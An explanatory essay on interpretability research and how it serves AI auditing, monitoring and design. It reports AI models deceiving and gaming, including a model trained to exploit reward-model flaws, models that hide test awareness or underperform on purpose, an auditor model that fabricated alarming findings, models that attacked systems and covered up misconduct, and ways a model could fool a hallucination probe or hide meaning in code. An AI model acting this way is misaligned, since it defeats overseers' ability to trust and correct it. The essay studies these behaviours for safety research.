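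Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not have. They represented each concept as a direction in one of the network's layers. To find candidates, they used the search in which AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves. For a given position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step:

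minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

Here z⁺_t holds the activations that *t* moves into the preferred line, z⁻_t holds those for the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping that sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero. The following example uses invented activations for a layer of three neurons.

| Moves ahead | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
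|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | (0, −2, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |

If the preferred line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at each step, which rules out v = 0, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0, 0.5). The margin is exactly 1 at both steps, and only the third neuron is used. The other two neurons also differ between the lines, but not consistently. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points, so that fewer directions would meet the requirement by chance.

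Most candidate concepts were either familiar or useful in only one position, so the researchers filtered them. In the main filter, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the rest, the student learned much faster from positions illustrating the concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games.

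The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set of activations better reconstructed each concept's direction. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games did better, which removed another 27.1 percent.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved a new set that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

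| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The overall change is too large to be luck alone, but the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts, such as that the answer in this study was usually a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it less likely to affect players of this strength, who always search for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have distinguished between these explanations, but the study used this control only with the student network.

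In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen several moves later and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, so the new lesson was using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice.

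The study confirms a guess that Olah made about AlphaZero's relative AlphaGo Zero, that it had abstractions which people lacked but could learn with effort. It is a less pure example of microscope AI, because the grandmasters learned the concepts by studying AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. Looking inside the network helped them choose which moves to show. They did not need circuits for this, because a direction in a late layer was enough, and they never worked out how AlphaZero computes any of the concepts.

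### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

In biology, studying a model produced a finding that people could state in one sentence. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model of human DNA and its chemical marks, built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from free-floating DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire's analysis suggested that the model was relying on the length of the fragments, which Goodfire describes as a new class of biomarker for the disease.

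To test the idea, Goodfire trained a simple model on the lengths alone, without Pleiades. Its AUROC was 0.78, meaning that if one person with Alzheimer's and one without are picked at random, the model gives the person with the disease the higher score 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people would catch about 42 percent of patients. That is well short of a usable test on its own, but it shows that the lengths carry real information in these data. Goodfire described its study of the signal's robustness as a pilot.

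This finding is closer than the chess study to what Olah meant, because it no longer depends on the network. A doctor could measure fragment lengths without running Pleiades. It is also modest, since it concerns a single quantity that the researchers knew how to measure. The lengths might differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as how clinics collect and store blood, and only samples from new patients at other clinics can rule that out.

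Here too, the researchers found the knowledge in a representation. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and a coauthor of the grandmaster study, gave the fragment lengths as an example of a quantity that a model represents as a continuous curve in its activations. A sparse autoencoder would divide such a curve into many short pieces, with a separate feature for each range of lengths. McGrath argued that researchers should describe the whole curve, because that is simpler and because a circuit has to work for every value along it.

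Circuits research has produced one comparable result. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 before neuroscientists reported a similar preference in mouse neurons.

### The auditing game

Olah ranked auditing first because it lets developers examine what a model has learned before they release it, and discard it and train another if they find something dangerous. He wanted audits to be systematic, so that finding a problem would not depend on luck. His argument assumed that the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

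The Clarity team measured its progress with a game. One researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labeled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher, the auditor, received only the altered network and had to work out what had changed. The auditor could use interpretability tools but could not look at examples of the network's mistakes.

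An invented example shows how an auditor could win. Suppose that the alteration adds one unit to the last layer, with the activation

u = max(0, dog + cat − 1.5)

and a weight of 10 from this unit to the logit for "rifle". The two inputs come from a dog detector and a cat detector.

| Picture | dog | cat | u | Added to "rifle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
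| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Ordinary tests could miss this, because few photographs in a test set contain both animals. But an auditor who listed the strongest inputs to "rifle" would immediately find the unit and see that animals activate it.

This would have been harder in the real InceptionV1. The team understood the late layers least, and a neuron like 4e:55 already seemed to combine cats and cars without any tampering. An auditor who finds a strange combination in such a layer cannot tell whether someone planted it. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* explains the game but does not report how often the auditors won.

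In 2021 Hubinger proposed turning the auditing game into a research program for language models. An attacker would plant the largest flaw that could escape notice, and an auditor who had never seen the original model would describe the flaw as completely as possible. At first, people could play both roles with help from AI. Hubinger mainly wanted to automate the auditor, for example by training a language model on many attacks, each paired with the correct diagnosis.

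### The blind audit of 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the game in 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which automatically score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The resulting model did whatever the documents described as scoring well with reward models, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It even exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

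Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches through the training data.

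This is good evidence that an audit can find a flaw that someone has hidden on purpose, which nobody had shown for a language model of this kind when Hubinger made his proposal. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the three successful teams had the weights and the data while the unsuccessful one had neither, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of one from the other. The invented documents also discussed the flaws openly, so a team that found them by searching would have had most of the answer. Auditors of a model whose bad objective arose by accident might have no such documents to find.

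The autoencoders gave the teams a set of features and, for each one, a list of the texts that activated it. The teams did not have to trace how the model turned its objective into an answer. The 2019 game was about changes to weights, but in the 2025 audit the teams had to work out what the model was trying to do, and a suggestive feature can be enough for that.

### Reading activations as sentences

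A newer method removes some doubt about the role of the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the autoencoder's list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that description alone. The researchers trained the two copies together to make the estimate as close to the original as possible. A description that omits something important will lead to a poor reconstruction, so training should favor informative descriptions.

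Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but gave no sign of this in its answers. This matters to an auditor because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

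The method has an obvious weakness, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out: nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being readable or true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which an odd choice of words stands for something else, and still reconstruct the activations well. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed the audit's findings with independent methods. Independent confirmation is essential because a fluent sentence is more persuasive than a feature visualization and can be just as misleading.

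### Auditors who only ask questions

Interpretability also has to compete with methods that don't examine a model's internals. Developers increasingly use one language model to audit another by talking to it in many invented situations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) improved such an auditor by rewarding it for good investigations. They gave the target models hidden behaviors through instructions that the auditor could not see.

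At first, Rosu and Wang rewarded the auditor for each investigation separately, and it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made half of the practice targets harmless. The table compares the resulting auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

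| | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the audit | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the situations | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor scored 99.6 on a measure of how well it avoided false alarms. It also handled harder targets, whose behavior came from training instead of instructions. But Rosu and Wang also report that tests with AuditBench, a collection of models from earlier in 2026, had shown that the auditing systems developers use largely fail against targets prepared to resist them. Such targets are the strongest reason to want access to a model's internals.

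Looking inside a model is not always the best approach, even when the model is hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studied models that deliberately perform below their ability, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Clever prompts asking the models to do their best were unreliable. A little further training worked every time, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. This sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can use this method without understanding its neurons.

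### Neurons as detectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, from late November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons were useful for safety. A neuron fires only in certain contexts, so it might serve as a detector, and its output vector might be used to steer the model. The researchers or a Claude agent chose neurons by reading descriptions of what makes each one fire and what its output adds.

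For detecting harmful text, the chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as methods that need training. Neurons are therefore most useful where nobody has collected labeled examples, perhaps because the problem is new. Google DeepMind's team had reached much the same conclusion about autoencoder features in 2025.

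Neurons seem more valuable for comparing two models. In 2019 the Clarity team was already working on "model diffing", which describes the differences between two networks using concepts instead of numbers. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. Their test models had hidden triggers, had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's seemingly innocent text. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and some of the methods needed only the weights. The extra training mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so labels written for the original model remain useful to an auditor.

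The same comparison exposed a problem with unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They usually judge success by whether the model fails a test on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten material about cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In the methods that generalized best, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. A model that suppresses the facts would fail the test just as if it had lost them, but someone might be able to undo the suppression. This is probably the best recent example of what Olah hoped auditing would do, since it found a fault that the usual test cannot detect.

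The work still required only part of the original program. The researchers needed to know what individual neurons do and how training had changed them, but not a complete circuit from input to output. Comparing a model with its earlier version is also easier than auditing one from scratch, which the players of the 2019 game had to do.

### Watching models while they work

Agents created a need for monitoring during use, which the 2019 plan had not emphasized. An audit before release examines a model once, but an agent can misbehave at any time over many hours of work. After the attack on Hugging Face, Goodfire reported that models have a clear internal signal when they cheat on a task to get a reward, and it trained probes to detect that signal. A probe adds very little computation, so it can check an agent continuously. Developers can learn from a probe that something is wrong, but not much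 about why.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah had built around the goal of reverse engineering whole models, moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team had shifted over the past year toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned thoughts that a model does not express and on tracing the causes of bad behavior that has already occurred.

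Lindsey's reasons were mostly about the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning will miss more. Claude and other AI models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not supposed to do. Investigators of such incidents want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, and its own account may be unreliable. These investigations are audits in Olah's sense, although they often begin after the damage is done instead of before release.

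### Designing models and grading their reasoning

Olah's second use was deliberate design. He thought researchers mostly tried things until a score improved, and hoped they would instead work out why a model behaved as it did and change it on purpose. He compared them to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood. Such people may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen someone calculate the loads, they find a bridge built without calculations alarming. He had founded *Distill* partly so that researchers who worked this way could get academic credit.

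He accepted that this might also speed up AI progress. That depended on whether understanding networks could beat automated searches for better designs. If it couldn't, interpretability would lose one of its benefits but wouldn't speed up AI progress either. The best example he could give in 2019 was an explanation of why checkerboard patterns appear in images made by neural networks, which showed engineers how to avoid them.

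Goodfire has since separated the weights that a language model uses to memorize facts from those it uses for more general reasoning. Removing the memorization weights improved the model's performance on some reasoning tasks. In early 2026 the company, newly valued at $1.25 billion, made what it calls intentional design a main part of its research, aiming to control what a model learns during training as well as examine it afterward. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that this depends on finding the right units. If developers want to change how a model treats every day of the week, for example, correcting Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to appear in the training data does little good.

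The remaining use, feedback on how a model reaches its answers, carries the most risk. Developers could reward sound internal computation as well as right answers, much as a teacher gives credit for good reasoning when students show their work. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned in 2018 that training a model to look right in an interface "may lead to the model fooling us". The auditor that Rosu and Wang first trained showed this problem on a small scale when it learned to satisfy its judge without doing the work.

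Goodfire's attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts, shows how developers might lower the risk. The company trained a probe to recognize hallucinations from a model's activations and then penalized the model when the probe responded. If *y* is the text that the model writes, the obvious penalty is

p(h_model(y))

where h_model gives the activations of the model in training and p is the probe's score. The model can lower this penalty by writing fewer false statements. It can also keep writing them and change its activations so that the probe no longer notices. Goodfire therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the same text:

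p(h_frozen(y))

Training cannot change the frozen copy's activations, so the model can lower this penalty only by changing its text. This rules out the easiest way to deceive, but the model might still find false statements that the copy fails to recognize. The method also gives up part of the original idea. Because the copy processes only the text, the method rewards text that looks honest to an earlier version of the model and does not check the reasoning of the version being trained.

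Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, and McGrath argued that developers should avoid working against the training process. A large model can change in so many ways that training will usually produce a way around a prohibition, so it is safer to make the honest solution the easiest to learn. They agreed that the techniques are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most capable models yet.
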